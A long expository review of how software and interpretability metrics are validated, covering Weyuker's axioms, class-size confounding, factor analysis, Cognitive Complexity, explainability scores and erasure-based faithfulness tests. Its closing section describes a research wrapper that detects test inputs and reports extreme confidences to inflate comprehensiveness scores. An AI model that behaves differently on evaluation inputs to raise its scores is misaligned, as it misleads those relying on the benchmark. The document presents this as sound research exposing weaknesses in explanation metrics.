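In *On Weyuker's axioms for software complexity measures*, Cherniavsky and Smith (1991) constructed a metric that has all nine of Weyuker's properties but no practical use. They concluded that the properties are necessary but not sufficient. In *Software Measurement*, Fenton (1994) considered this criticism invalid because Weyuker had never claimed that the properties were sufficient. Cherniavsky and Smith's example is still a good reason not to treat having all nine properties as validation.

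Fenton had a different objection, that Weyuker's list mixes incompatible ideas of complexity. Monotonicity suits size, because adding code never makes a program smaller, but it doesn't suit difficulty of understanding, because an extra definition can make the rest of a program clearer. Interaction suits difficulty but not size, because adding the same code to two programs of equal size leaves them equal in size. A metric with both properties would therefore measure neither size nor difficulty. Researchers continued to use the list anyway. *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (2014) applied it to a count of the data-flow dependencies in a program, to supplement empirical tests.

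### Fenton's argument against a single complexity score

Fenton also argued that the search for a general measure of software complexity is "doomed to failure". The argument relies on the representation condition, which requires a metric to rank one program above another exactly when people judge the first to be more complex.

Suppose Q is a long program made of plain steps, Q′ is the same program with an extra nested loop, and P is a short function that calls itself. Programmers agree that Q′ is more complex than Q, but they can't agree on how P compares with either. Since they rank P neither above nor below Q or Q′, M(P) must equal both M(Q) and M(Q′). Then M(Q) = M(Q′), which contradicts their agreement that Q′ is more complex than Q.

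Disagreements like this are likely if complexity combines several attributes, as Fenton believed. *Key Software Metrics* describes complexity as a high-level notion made up of many attributes, for which no single measure can exist. If people rank one program as more complex than another only when it is both longer and more tangled, they will leave many pairs unranked.

The argument is logically sound, but one can relax its requirement. People may fail to rank two programs only because the difference in complexity is too small to notice. The rule could then be that people judge A more complex than B exactly when M(A) > M(B) + δ, where δ is the smallest noticeable difference. With δ = 1, scores of 0 for Q, 0.75 for P and 1.5 for Q′ fit all the judgements above.

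The threshold can handle small differences, but it fails if the disagreement is large enough, as it can be when programs are complex in different ways. If we add a program Q″ that everyone finds more complex than Q′ but nobody can rank against P, then Q″ must score more than 2δ above Q, because two noticeable steps separate them. But P must score within δ of both Q and Q″, so their scores can't be more than 2δ apart.

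Another option is to require agreement in one direction only. *When a software measure is not a measure* discusses a proposal by Melton and colleagues that M(F) ≤ M(F′) whenever people rank F no higher than F′. This condition is too weak on its own, because a metric that gave every program the same score would satisfy it. A stricter version would require a higher score wherever people agree that one program is more complex. For any finite set of programs whose agreed ranking has no cycles, some metric meets this requirement. But the metric would also rank the pairs that people left unranked, and its designer would have decided those rankings.

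In *Validation in the Software Metric Development Process*, van den Berg and van den Broek (1995) tested whether people's judgements are consistent enough for a single scale, using something much narrower than general complexity. Novice programmers read type expressions, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns, and wrote an example of each. The researchers used the time this took as their measure of comprehensibility, then checked whether the resulting order met the requirements for an ordinal scale, which it did only for subsets of the expressions. Even so, a formula based on the structure of the expressions predicted new participants' times on new expressions well, with a correlation of 0.80. Fenton's conclusion about general complexity therefore looks right, but a narrow metric can still be useful. Fenton also thought that measurement theory could help validate measures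 of specific attributes.

### The Kitchenham framework and the dispute over scales

One response to Fenton's argument is to give several scores instead of one. *Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation* (Kitchenham, Pfleeger and Fenton, 1995) recommended lists of separate measurements over "artificially contrived scalars", meaning single numbers that combine unlike things. A class could then have one score for size and another for coupling, without anyone having to decide how many lines of code equal one connection.

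Their framework breaks validation into parts. As *A New Suite of Metrics for Object-Oriented Software* summarises it, a metric needs an entity, an attribute, a unit and a scale type. For CBO, the entity is a class, the attribute is coupling and the unit is one connected class. Kitchenham and colleagues add five models, each of which can be wrong independently of the others:

- a *unit definition model* says what counts as a connection;
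- an *instrumentation model* says how a tool detects one;
- an *attribute relationship model* says how coupling relates to other attributes, such as the effort of changing code;
- a *measurement protocol* fixes the procedure, for example whether to include library classes, so that different people get the same score;
- an *entity population model* says what scores are normal for a given kind of program.

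Kitchenham and colleagues argued in their framework that the properties used to define a measure should not restrict its scale type. Morasca, Briand and colleagues, including Weyuker, disagreed in *Comments on "Towards a Framework for Software Measurement Validation"* (1997), and also said that the framework misinterpreted Weyuker's properties.

The "more than the sum" property assumes more than an ordinal scale, because it compares the score of a whole with the sum of its parts' scores. If P scores 2, Q scores 3 and their combination P;Q scores 6, the whole exceeds the sum. On an ordinal scale, every score can be replaced by its square root, because this keeps the order. The scores then become about 1.41, 1.73 and 2.45, and the whole is less than the sum.

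Kitchenham and colleagues argue that a definition should not build in this assumption, because doing so would exclude ordinal measures that might be good. But for some attributes the assumption is part of the meaning. A measure of program length, for example, would be poor if the lengths of two programs didn't add up when programmers joined them. The case for additivity is much weaker for cohesion, since two well-organised classes may have nothing to do with each other. Whether a defining property may restrict the scale seems to depend on the attribute, so neither side's rule works for every metric.

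Briand, El Emam and Morasca, in *On the Application of Measurement Theory in Software Engineering*, had already questioned strict rules about which statistics can be used with each measurement scale. In the 1996 version, they accept that their approach may violate measurement theory but argue that the practical consequences are small compared with the benefits to researchers.

Meneely, Smith and Williams later reviewed the debate in *Software Metrics Validation Criteria*. They narrowed 2,288 search results to 20 publications, from which they extracted 47 criteria for a valid metric. Some of the criteria conflict, so no metric can be expected to meet them all. Meneely and colleagues advise researchers to choose criteria that show whether a metric suits its intended use.

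This advice is sensible, but a metric can be useful without measuring the property it is named after. If a coupling metric predicts faults only because it correlates with code size, it can still help a team decide where to test, but its predictions are no reason to expect that reducing coupling will prevent faults.

### Faults and class size

Most early validation studies of object-oriented metrics tested whether the metrics predicted faults. Researchers scored the classes in a system, identified the ones with faults, and checked one metric at a time for a correlation. El Emam and colleagues argued that this method ignored class size as an alternative explanation. Large classes have more room for faults and also tend to score higher on many metrics.

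Their argument uses *odds ratios*. If 91 highly coupled classes are faulty and 19 are not, the odds of a fault are 91 to 19. An odds ratio divides these odds by the odds for classes with low coupling, so a ratio of 1 means that coupling makes no difference. El Emam and colleagues give this hypothetical example:

| Classes | High coupling: faulty / not | Low coupling: faulty / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
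| All | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large only | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| Small only | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

The odds of a fault are 10 to 1 in large classes and 1 to 10 in small ones, regardless of coupling. Coupling looks like a powerful predictor of faults across all classes only because most of the highly coupled classes are large.

El Emam and colleagues then studied 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. Developers had traced failures reported by users to faults in 70 of them. For each metric, El Emam and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a fault change when the score rises by one standard deviation, first with the metric alone and then with lines of code added to the model.

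| Metric | Rank correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, metric alone | Odds multiplier, controlling for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

After controlling for size, none of the metrics had a statistically significant relationship with faults. DIT had no significant relationship with faults even when tested on its own, and too few classes had children to test NOC. The last metric in the table comes from a different suite, by Lorenz and Kidd.

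The metrics may still carry information beyond size. WMC and RFC follow line count so closely that a sample of 174 classes gives little evidence about their separate effects. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed another team's data on 32 classes and found that several design metrics, including the number of attributes in a class, still predicted faults after controlling for size. They described their results as "not the last word", but urged researchers to recheck earlier validations.

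Studies also disagreed about whether deeper inheritance, measured by DIT, raises or lowers the odds of a fault. An increase of one standard deviation in DIT multiplied those odds by 0.57 in one industrial system and by 2.31 in a set of student systems. The researchers attributed the industrial result to a deliberate decision to put most of the functionality near the top of the hierarchy, which left little in the deeper classes. *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics* (2000) found a curved relationship between DIT and faults in a commercial Java program. The same DIT score can therefore mean different things in different designs.

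### Partial correlation

Researchers often control for size with *partial correlation*, which measures how two quantities vary together after removing what a third can account for. Consider four classes:

| Class | Lines | Coupling | Faults | Coupling relative to average for its size | Faults relative to average for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
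| C | 300 | 8 | 9 | −1 | +1 |
| D | 300 | 10 | 7 | +1 | −1 |

The correlation between coupling and faults is 0.90. The last two columns subtract the average for classes of the same length, and the correlation between them is 0. In this example, knowing a class's coupling doesn't help predict its faults once we know its length.

For coupling x, faults y and size z, the general formula is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

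In the example, size has a correlation of about 0.95 with both coupling and faults. The product of these two correlations is 0.90, which cancels r(xy), the correlation between coupling and faults. If r(xy) is larger than the product, some correlation remains after controlling for size.

*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* applied this test to 52 metrics on 118 software components that combine code with instructions to a language model. The outcome was maintenance activity, such as the number of bug fixes. Only ten metrics kept a significant partial correlation. The correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell to 0.06, but RFC, unlike in the telecommunications study, kept a correlation of 0.30.

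### Objections to controlling for size

Evanco (2003) argued in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"* that size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the metric, but developers can measure many object-oriented metrics before they can measure size. Evanco also gave examples in which adding size to a model of faults made the model internally inconsistent.

The causal objection matters because a design decision might affect faults through size. Suppose connecting a class to many others forces programmers to write more code, and the extra code contains faults. Coupling then causes faults, with size as the intermediate step, or *mediator*, and controlling for size would remove the effect researchers wanted to find. The four classes in the table could have come from this process or from one in which size increases both coupling and faults, and the partial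 correlation is 0 either way.

Evanco's point about timing doesn't show which explanation is correct. A developer may know from the start that a class must do a great deal, and this could increase both its coupling and its length before anyone measures either. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change coupling while holding the task fixed, then measure code size and count the faults.

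For prediction, the causal question matters less. Even a design metric that adds nothing to line count may help before the code exists.

Later studies disagree about the effect of class size. Tahir and Xiao (2021) report that a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues agreed with El Emam and colleagues that size distorts the validation of most object-oriented metrics. But *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models* could not confirm a consistent effect across systems. It concluded that class size does not fully explain the relationship between the metrics and faults, and recommends checking each system separately. Wilson (2011), in a review of *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, quotes a larger study of C files in which complexity metrics added nothing beyond line count. That study measured whole files, where complexity tends to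 correlate more strongly with length than it does in single functions.

### Factor analysis of 63 metrics

Fault studies can't show which construct a metric measures, because many properties of code could lead to faults. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (Arif, Kuutila and Ralph, 2026) instead tests whether metrics that supposedly measure the same construct vary together. It treats coupling, cohesion and other properties as latent variables, each with several metrics as indicators.

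They began with *exploratory factor analysis*, which looks for a few unobserved factors that could explain the correlations among many metrics. A metric's *loading* on a factor measures how closely the metric follows that factor. If two metrics have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and share no other influence, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The analysis estimates the loadings from the observed correlations.

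Arif and colleagues computed 96 metrics with three software tools and kept 63. They excluded class metrics that sum the scores of individual methods, including cyclomatic complexity, which left the study with no complexity construct. They also removed nine metrics that duplicated others so closely that the calculation failed.

They analysed the remaining 54 metrics on 1,279 classes from Apache Maven, a tool for building Java software. Eight factors gave an unclear result, so they settled on six. They deleted ten metrics that no factor explained well and ten that followed a different factor than expected. They then tested the other 34 on 22 randomly selected open-source Java projects using *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which researchers decide in advance which metric belongs to which factor and estimate the loadings on new data. Ten metrics had low loadings, which left 24.

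| Construct | Metrics in the confirmatory analysis | Metrics retained |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 18 | 11 |
| Out-coupling (dependence on other classes) | 3 | 3 |
| In-coupling (use by other classes) | 3 | 3 |
| Cohesion | 3 | 2 |
| Inheritance by subclasses | 4 | 2 |
| Inheritance from superclasses | 3 | 3 |

Much of the Chidamber and Kemerer suite did badly. The factors explained too little of the variation in RFC, one version of LCOM followed size instead of cohesion, and NOC had low loadings on the new projects. CBO combines incoming and outgoing connections, and in the model JHawk's version belonged with in-coupling while Understand's belonged with out-coupling. Designite's version of DIT had correlations of only 0.27 and 0.33 with the other two tools' versions, although all three were meant to measure the same thing.

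The discriminant evidence was stronger for the coupling factors. The size factor had a correlation of 0.31 with out-coupling and 0.15 with in-coupling, so the coupling factors in these projects were not simply measures of size. The study didn't test whether either kind of coupling predicts faults or makes code harder to understand.

Arif and colleagues overstate the evidence for some of the 24 metrics when they say that their results "strongly support" the metrics' construct validity. All 11 retained size metrics count lines, statements or semicolons, so their agreement is unsurprising. They praise the size construct for including method counts as well as line counts, but the method counts had loadings of only 0.36. Cohesion and inheritance by subclasses each have two retained metrics, fewer than the three per construct that the study required.

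The deletions also made the factors look more like the theory, because they removed each metric that followed an unexpected factor. The new projects could have shown that the model was poor, but Arif and colleagues chose not to report overall fit indices, which compare the correlations a model implies with those in the data. Without them, we can't tell whether a different set of constructs would have fitted better. The model also gave two metrics a slightly negative error variance, which is impossible and can result from near-duplicate indicators. The study covers only open-source Java code and three tools.

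Arif and colleagues recommend replacing individual metrics with factor scores, which combine several indicators according to how they relate to the construct. That could reduce the influence of one tool's counting rules, but only if the indicators differ enough. The two retained cohesion metrics are both versions of LCOM from the same tool, so a factor score built from them would add little to LCOM itself.

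## Scores for how understandable a program or model is to people

Coupling and cohesion are properties of code, and programmers care about them mostly because they expect tangled code to be hard to follow. Other metrics are meant to score that difficulty directly. One for source code is already widely used, and researchers have proposed similar scores for algorithms, explanations and the concepts inside neural networks. Each gives a single number, so Fenton's doubts about a general complexity score apply here too.

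### Cognitive Complexity

SonarSource, a maker of code-analysis tools, introduced Cognitive Complexity in 2017 to measure how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, describe its three counting rules:

- Shorthand that condenses several statements into one adds nothing, and neither does declaring a function.
- Each break in the straight-through flow adds 1. Breaks include loops, conditions, jumps, error handlers, sequences of logical operators and functions that call themselves.
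- A control structure inside another one adds 1 more for each level of nesting.

The following function collects the prime numbers from a list:

```
for each number n in the list      +1
    if n is prime                  +2
        add n to the result
```

Cognitive Complexity addresses the complaint that McCabe's cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. In a function with an IF inside a loop, the loop adds 1 and the IF adds 2, 1 for breaking the flow and 1 for being nested, so the function scores 3. A function that uses a switch statement to choose among three messages scores only 1, because the whole switch counts once. Cyclomatic complexity, counted as decisions plus one, is 3 for both functions.

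The nesting rule also means that splitting code up can lower the total. If programmers move the IF into its own function, it is no longer inside a loop and adds only 1, so the total falls from 3 to 2. Total cyclomatic complexity would rise from 3 to 4. A reader still has to follow the same two decisions, but now in two places.

In its first evaluation, SonarSource checked whether development teams in 22 open-source projects fixed the code its tool flagged, and reported an acceptance rate of 77%. This shows that developers act on the warnings, but they might do so even if the metric were wrong. Muñoz Barón and colleagues did not consider the evaluation sufficient validation, and looked for evidence from people reading code.

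### Reading time, correct answers and ratings

A meta-analysis used ten earlier experiments with usable data, covering 427 code snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. For each experiment, it averaged the participants' results on each snippet and correlated the averages with Cognitive Complexity. It then combined the correlations across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments | Snippets | Combined correlation | Range |
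|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correctness | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rating (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer over snippets with high scores and rated them as harder, but were almost as accurate on them. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants compensated by spending more time. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why participants in one experiment did much better on the high-scoring snippets.

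The combined outcome multiplies a snippet's time, as a share of the longest time in the experiment, by how far its correctness falls below the highest. So the snippet that people answered most accurately gets a difficulty of 0, even if it took them the longest.

The correlation with time is the best evidence for the metric, but it has the same weakness as the early fault studies. Longer code takes longer to read and has more room for loops and conditions, and the meta-analysis did not adjust for length. Muñoz Barón and colleagues cite a study by Scalabrino and colleagues in which only one of 121 metrics correlated with time, at 0.11. That was a single experiment, so we can't infer from it how well a line count would have done across all ten.

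Averaging over participants also removes the differences between readers, so a score that has a correlation of 0.54 with the average time will usually have a lower correlation with the time any particular programmer takes.

Most of the snippets had low scores. SonarQube, SonarSource's analysis tool, warns programmers by default when a function scores above 15, and only two of the experiments included any snippets that high. Muñoz Barón and colleagues therefore don't recommend a limit. They call Cognitive Complexity the first validated, purely code-based metric to reflect some aspects of understandability. The evidence supports the narrower claim that it predicts average reading time for short snippets, though differences in snippet length may explain part of that relationship.

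### A cognitive complexity score for algorithms

*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) proposes a score that has a similar name but a different formula, and that depends on the reader as well as the algorithm. It draws on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a few items in mind at once but can treat a familiar procedure as one item. For example, someone who knows how to take an average doesn't have to think separately about adding and dividing.

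The calculation starts from the algorithm's control-flow graph, the same kind of diagram that McCabe used. It replaces groups of steps with single operations wherever the reader already knows the combined procedure. Each remaining operation n has a load of

CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1,

where C(n) is the number of conditions the reader must keep in mind and P(n) is the number of earlier operations that feed directly into n. The score is the sum of e^CL(n) over all the operations, with e ≈ 2.718. A higher score means a less interpretable algorithm.

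Suppose an algorithm calculates total revenue by multiplying each item's price by the quantity sold and adding up the results. For a reader who treats these as two operations, multiplication has a load of 1, and addition has a load of 2 because it depends on the multiplication. A reader who knows the dot product, which is the same calculation on two lists of numbers, has only one operation to follow.

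| Task | Reader who doesn't know the dot product | Reader who does |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² ≈ 10.1 | e ≈ 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | e² + e³ ≈ 27.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| Only items priced above $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ ≈ 74.7 | e³ ≈ 20.1 |

Under the theory, load grows faster than the number of items to keep in mind, but how much faster is not specified. Lalor and Guo chose powers of e and accept that other functions could replace them. The choice can reverse a ranking. Eight unconnected operations with a load of 1 score 8e, or about 21.7, while a single operation with a load of 3 scores about 20.1. With 3 in place of e, the scores are 24 and 27, so the single operation ranks as harder.

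Lalor and Guo claim four properties for the framework:

- **Universality.** It applies to every algorithm and user group, because any algorithm can be drawn as a control-flow graph.
- **Computability.** A computer can calculate the score.
- **Uniqueness.** A given algorithm and user group have exactly one score.
- **Monotonicity.** If one group knows everything that another group knows, and more, its score for an algorithm is never higher.

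The first three properties would make the score widely available and repeatable, but a count of the operations would have them too. Monotonicity is relevant to understanding, but it doesn't always hold. According to the proof, extra knowledge merges operations and so leaves fewer to add up. But a merged operation can have more inputs, and the score rises steeply with each input.

Suppose an algorithm adds three subtotals, each produced by an earlier operation. A reader who adds two numbers at a time needs two additions with two inputs each, which contribute 2e³, or about 40, to the score. A reader who can add all three at once needs one operation with three inputs, which contributes e⁴, or about 55, so the algorithm scores worse for the more capable reader.

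Lalor and Guo applied the score to two product recommendation algorithms without testing any readers. The first predicts a customer's rating from an overall average, adjusted for the product and the customer. It scores 172 for readers at either of two levels of mathematical knowledge. The second finds customers with similar tastes and averages their ratings. It scores 360 for the less knowledgeable readers and 259 for the others. The first algorithm's lower scores match the common view that it is more interpretable, but this is only one comparison. Counting operations gives the same order, with 6 for the first algorithm and 17 or 12 for the second.

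Lalor and Guo also argue that their score is "formative", meaning that it is built from the causes of interpretability rather than from effects such as reading times and test results. The distinction is fair, but the score still needs human evidence. If it captures the causes, people should do worse on algorithms that score higher. Nobody has shown this, yet Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for algorithms used in lending.

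### Degree of Explainability

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, score the text that accompanies a system instead of the system itself. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's theory that explaining means answering questions to produce understanding. A text's Degree of Explainability (DoX) increases with the number of basic questions, such as why, how and what, that it can answer about the things it should explain.

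To calculate DoX, someone lists the topics that need explaining, and software splits the text into short statements. For every topic and every basic question, a language model rates how relevant each statement is as an answer. It converts the question and the statement into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. The software then discards weak matches and near-duplicates, adds up the remaining ratings, and averages the sums over all topics and questions.

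In one example, the topics include angina and the heart. A sentence explaining that angina occurs when part of the heart is short of oxygen scores 0.29, while a sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0.

Because DoX adds up ratings, more text tends to raise it and almost never lowers it. If two statements about angina have relevance ratings of 0.6 and 0.4 for "why", their sum is 1.0. A third statement rated 0.2 raises it to 1.2, even if a reader would find the longer text harder to use. Sovrano and Vitali consider it necessary to add the ratings, because an average would not reward a text for covering more. They also assume that the text is true, so a false account of angina could score as high as a correct one.

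Their first test used two systems, one that predicts heart disease and one that decides on loans. Removing the output of the explanation software from each system's page lowered DoX from 1.49 to 0.53 for heart disease and from 1.52 to 0.46 for loans. This is a basic check, since a page should score lower without its explanation.

The human evidence comes from two experiments, with 103 and 89 participants. Participants took multiple-choice quizzes after using either a basic explanation page or a version with more than 50 additional web pages of background. The extra material raised DoX from 1.19 to 18.75 for the loan system and from 0.21 to 21.59 for the heart disease system. Participants who had it also did significantly better on the quizzes.

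This is weak support for DoX, because the comparison covered only quiz questions that the basic page could not answer, and people naturally do better when they have the answers. A word count would have predicted the same result. Sovrano and Vitali also took the topics for calculating DoX from the quizzes.

The heart disease experiment presented the extra material in three ways, from a long static document to an interactive tool that took questions. All three had the same DoX because they used the same sources. Sovrano and Vitali accept that such systems may differ in how well they work, and that DoX can't fully replace user studies. DoX may be useful for checking whether a set of documents covers the required topics. But if a law set a minimum score, a company could reach it by adding more pages.

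### Tests of readability scores for concepts

Researchers also score explanations of what goes on inside a model. A concept is a pattern of internal activity that is supposed to stand for one idea, such as compass directions. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested metrics for such concepts much as psychologists test questionnaires. It used 200 concepts from a small language model. Half were single neurons, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's activity using only a few of its many units at a time.

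The main readability metric measures the similarity between the embeddings of the words that activate a concept most strongly. A concept that responds to "north", "west" and "eastern" should score higher than one that responds to "gap", "going" and "maybe". A second version uses the words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. Faithfulness metrics measure how much the output changes when the concept is altered inside the model.

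Li and colleagues checked three kinds of reliability:

- **Test-retest.** They scored the same concepts twice. Only one metric fell short of their standard of 0.9. It asks a language model to describe a concept and then to predict the concept's activity from that description.
- **Subset.** They compared scores across ten batches of text. One faithfulness metric and two readability metrics based on how often words occur together fell short of 0.9.
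- **Inter-rater.** Three people rated the readability of every concept from 1 to 5. The rank correlations between pairs of raters were between 0.72 and 0.81.

They then tested validity by comparing the metrics with the human ratings. The embedding metric had a rank correlation of 0.70 with ratings of the words that activate a concept. Its second version reached 0.80 with ratings of the words the concept promotes. The language-model metric reached 0.67 on the first kind of rating, although it had failed the reliability check. Random error lowers correlations, so averaging several runs might have made it a better predictor than the embedding metric. A reliability cut-off can therefore reject a metric that would be adequate if averaged over more runs.

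The discriminant evidence was good, as readability and faithfulness metrics correlated at about 0.3 at most, which suggests that they measure different things. The two kinds of readability correlated at less than 0.15, so a single readability score would mix two nearly unrelated properties. Faithfulness metrics correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, and agreed more when they altered the concept or measured the change in the same way, so some of that agreement may come from shared methods.

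The human ratings are a narrow criterion. Raters were told to judge whether a concept's words shared a topic, a grammatical role or a form, which is close to what the embedding metric calculates. The result shows that software can imitate this judgement, but not that people who rate a concept highly can predict when it will be active. The raters came from the researchers' own institution, had at most five minutes per concept, and were paid by the number of concepts they rated, which rewards speed.

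### Close scores in the wrong order

Correlations and average errors can hide mistakes in ranking. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's score for how round or red an object is must rise whenever a person would say the object has become rounder or redder, because the score means nothing by itself. This requirement is the representation condition applied to the concepts a model uses.

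A model can fit people's scores closely and still fail this requirement by getting their order wrong. If people score the roundness of three apples as 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, a model that gives 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50 is off by at most 0.04 but reverses the order. A model that gives 5, 60 and 61 preserves the order even though its errors are huge.

Barbiero and colleagues tested whether models could correctly order copies of an image in increasingly strong red. They compared three models that researchers use to label images with concepts. The models often disagreed with each other and with the true order, and two of them could change their answer when the same two images swapped places. For the worst of the three, the researchers recovered the correct order by matching each image to the most similar of a set of examples already sorted by redness. The model's internal activity therefore contained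 information about the order that its answers didn't reflect.

Their theory also requires models to combine concepts in ways that the user can reason about. They trained language models that met this condition by adding up weighted scores for 623 concepts. The condition restricts the form of the calculation but not its length, and they didn't test whether anyone could follow a sum of 623 terms. They wrote that even the roughly 500 concepts behind another model's predictions would be difficult for a person to inspect.

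### User studies as the criterion

The obvious way to check a score for how well people understand something is to study people, but the result depends on who takes part. Sovrano and Vitali's heart disease system is meant for help-desk staff who decide whether a caller should speak to a doctor, but the study participants were university students, mostly on computing courses. Six of the ten data sets in the Cognitive Complexity meta-analysis came from students alone. Lalor and Guo's score at least includes the user group in the calculation, so anyone who reports it has to say who the readers are.

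How well a metric predicts understanding also depends on the task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of students' answers in a first-year programming exam. Cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting correlated significantly with how well students worked out a program's output by hand, but no metric correlated significantly with how well they explained in plain English what a program did. Someone can trace every step of a program without seeing its purpose, so a metric that predicts one skill may not predict the other.

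Studies of AI models use other tasks. Lalor and Guo list experiments that measured how accurately and quickly people predicted a model's output, and how well they could reconstruct an image from a model's simplified representation of it. Predicting outputs is a suitable test for users who have to anticipate what a system will do, but a test of finding faults would be better for an engineer who needs to repair it.

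Ratings are easier to collect than test results, but the two can disagree, as they did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The meta-analysis doesn't show how common such mismatches are in code reading, because it correlated each outcome with Cognitive Complexity, not with the other outcomes. Three of its data sets contain times, correct answers and ratings for the same snippets, so researchers could check this directly.

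Ratings are the right criterion for a score of how difficult something feels, but performance is better evidence for a score of understanding. Li and colleagues, for example, could have asked their raters to look at a concept's top words and then guess which new sentences would activate it. Researchers should report speed and accuracy separately because people can trade one for the other.

Lalor and Guo object that user studies are expensive, don't show why one algorithm is easier to understand than another, and apply only to a particular task. Being tied to a task is hardly a defect, since how understandable something is depends on what the reader needs to do with it. The expense is a good reason to want a score that costs less, but only a user study can show that the score works. The score can then replace further studies with similar readers, tasks and systems.

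## Faithfulness scores for feature attributions

Readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers score faithfulness by testing the model itself. Most of these tests apply to *feature attributions*, which assign each part of an input a share of the model's output. The parts are words in a film review and pixels in a photograph, where the attribution usually appears as a heat map.

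Attribution methods often disagree. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP divides the output among the words using a rule from game theory. Researchers have no record of the model's real reasons to check these methods against, so they compare the methods' faithfulness scores.

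### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common scores rely on erasure. If an explanation has found the words that matter, deleting them should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only those words should change it very little. Write f for the model's confidence in its original prediction, x for the input, e for the words the explanation selects, and x \ e for the remaining words. Then

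comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x \ e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a natural language processing (NLP) model that is 0.7 confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Its confidence falls to 0.4 without the words the explanation selects, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose those words are "like" and "great", and the model is 0.65 confident when it sees only them. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05.

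Many evaluations delete the top word, then the top two, and so on, and average the drops in confidence. Others change the formula. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop by the original confidence but keeps the same name for the score, so the 0.3 above would become 0.43.

Erasure can also penalise an accurate explanation. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." The model may rely on all three adjectives, but deleting any one leaves two others that support the same prediction.

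### Inputs the model never met in training

Deleting the words in the explanation, "like" and "great", leaves the review "I this movie. The acting is." *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that such inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training or is likely to see in use. The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 may mean that the deleted words mattered, or that broken grammar makes the model less confident in general. Comparing the drop with the effect of deleting random words removes only part of this error, because deleting a verb and an adjective damages a sentence differently from deleting two articles.

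One remedy is to delete the top-ranked features throughout the training data, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. The retrained model has been trained on incomplete inputs, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is no longer the model the explanation described. Another remedy is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, which helps only with models trained this way.

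### A wrapper that raises the scores

Hsia and colleagues showed how much the masked-input problem matters by building a wrapper around a model. They trained a detector to tell whether a text is an original review, only the explanation of a review, or a review with its explanation removed. For the last two it also guesses which label the original model predicted. The wrapper then does one of three things:

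- It passes an original review to the model and returns the model's answer unchanged.
- If it detects only an explanation, it reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
- If it detects a review without its explanation, it reports a confidence of 0 in that label.

In the example, the model still gives the full review a confidence of 0.7, but the wrapper lowers the confidence for "I this movie. The acting is." from 0.4 to 0. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest possible value for that prediction, even though the explanation is the same two words.

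The wrapper raised comprehensiveness for every explanation method on a set of film reviews. The table reverses the sign of sufficiency, as Hsia and colleagues do, so higher is better in every column.

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Sufficiency, sign reversed | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
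| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With the sign reversed, the two scores can't add up to more than 1. The wrapped versions averaged 0.78 on these reviews, compared with 0.14 without the wrapper. Sufficiency had little room to improve, because the original model was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the explanation. The random words are a null model because their selection didn't depend on the predictor, yet with the wrapper they outscored ordinary LIME.

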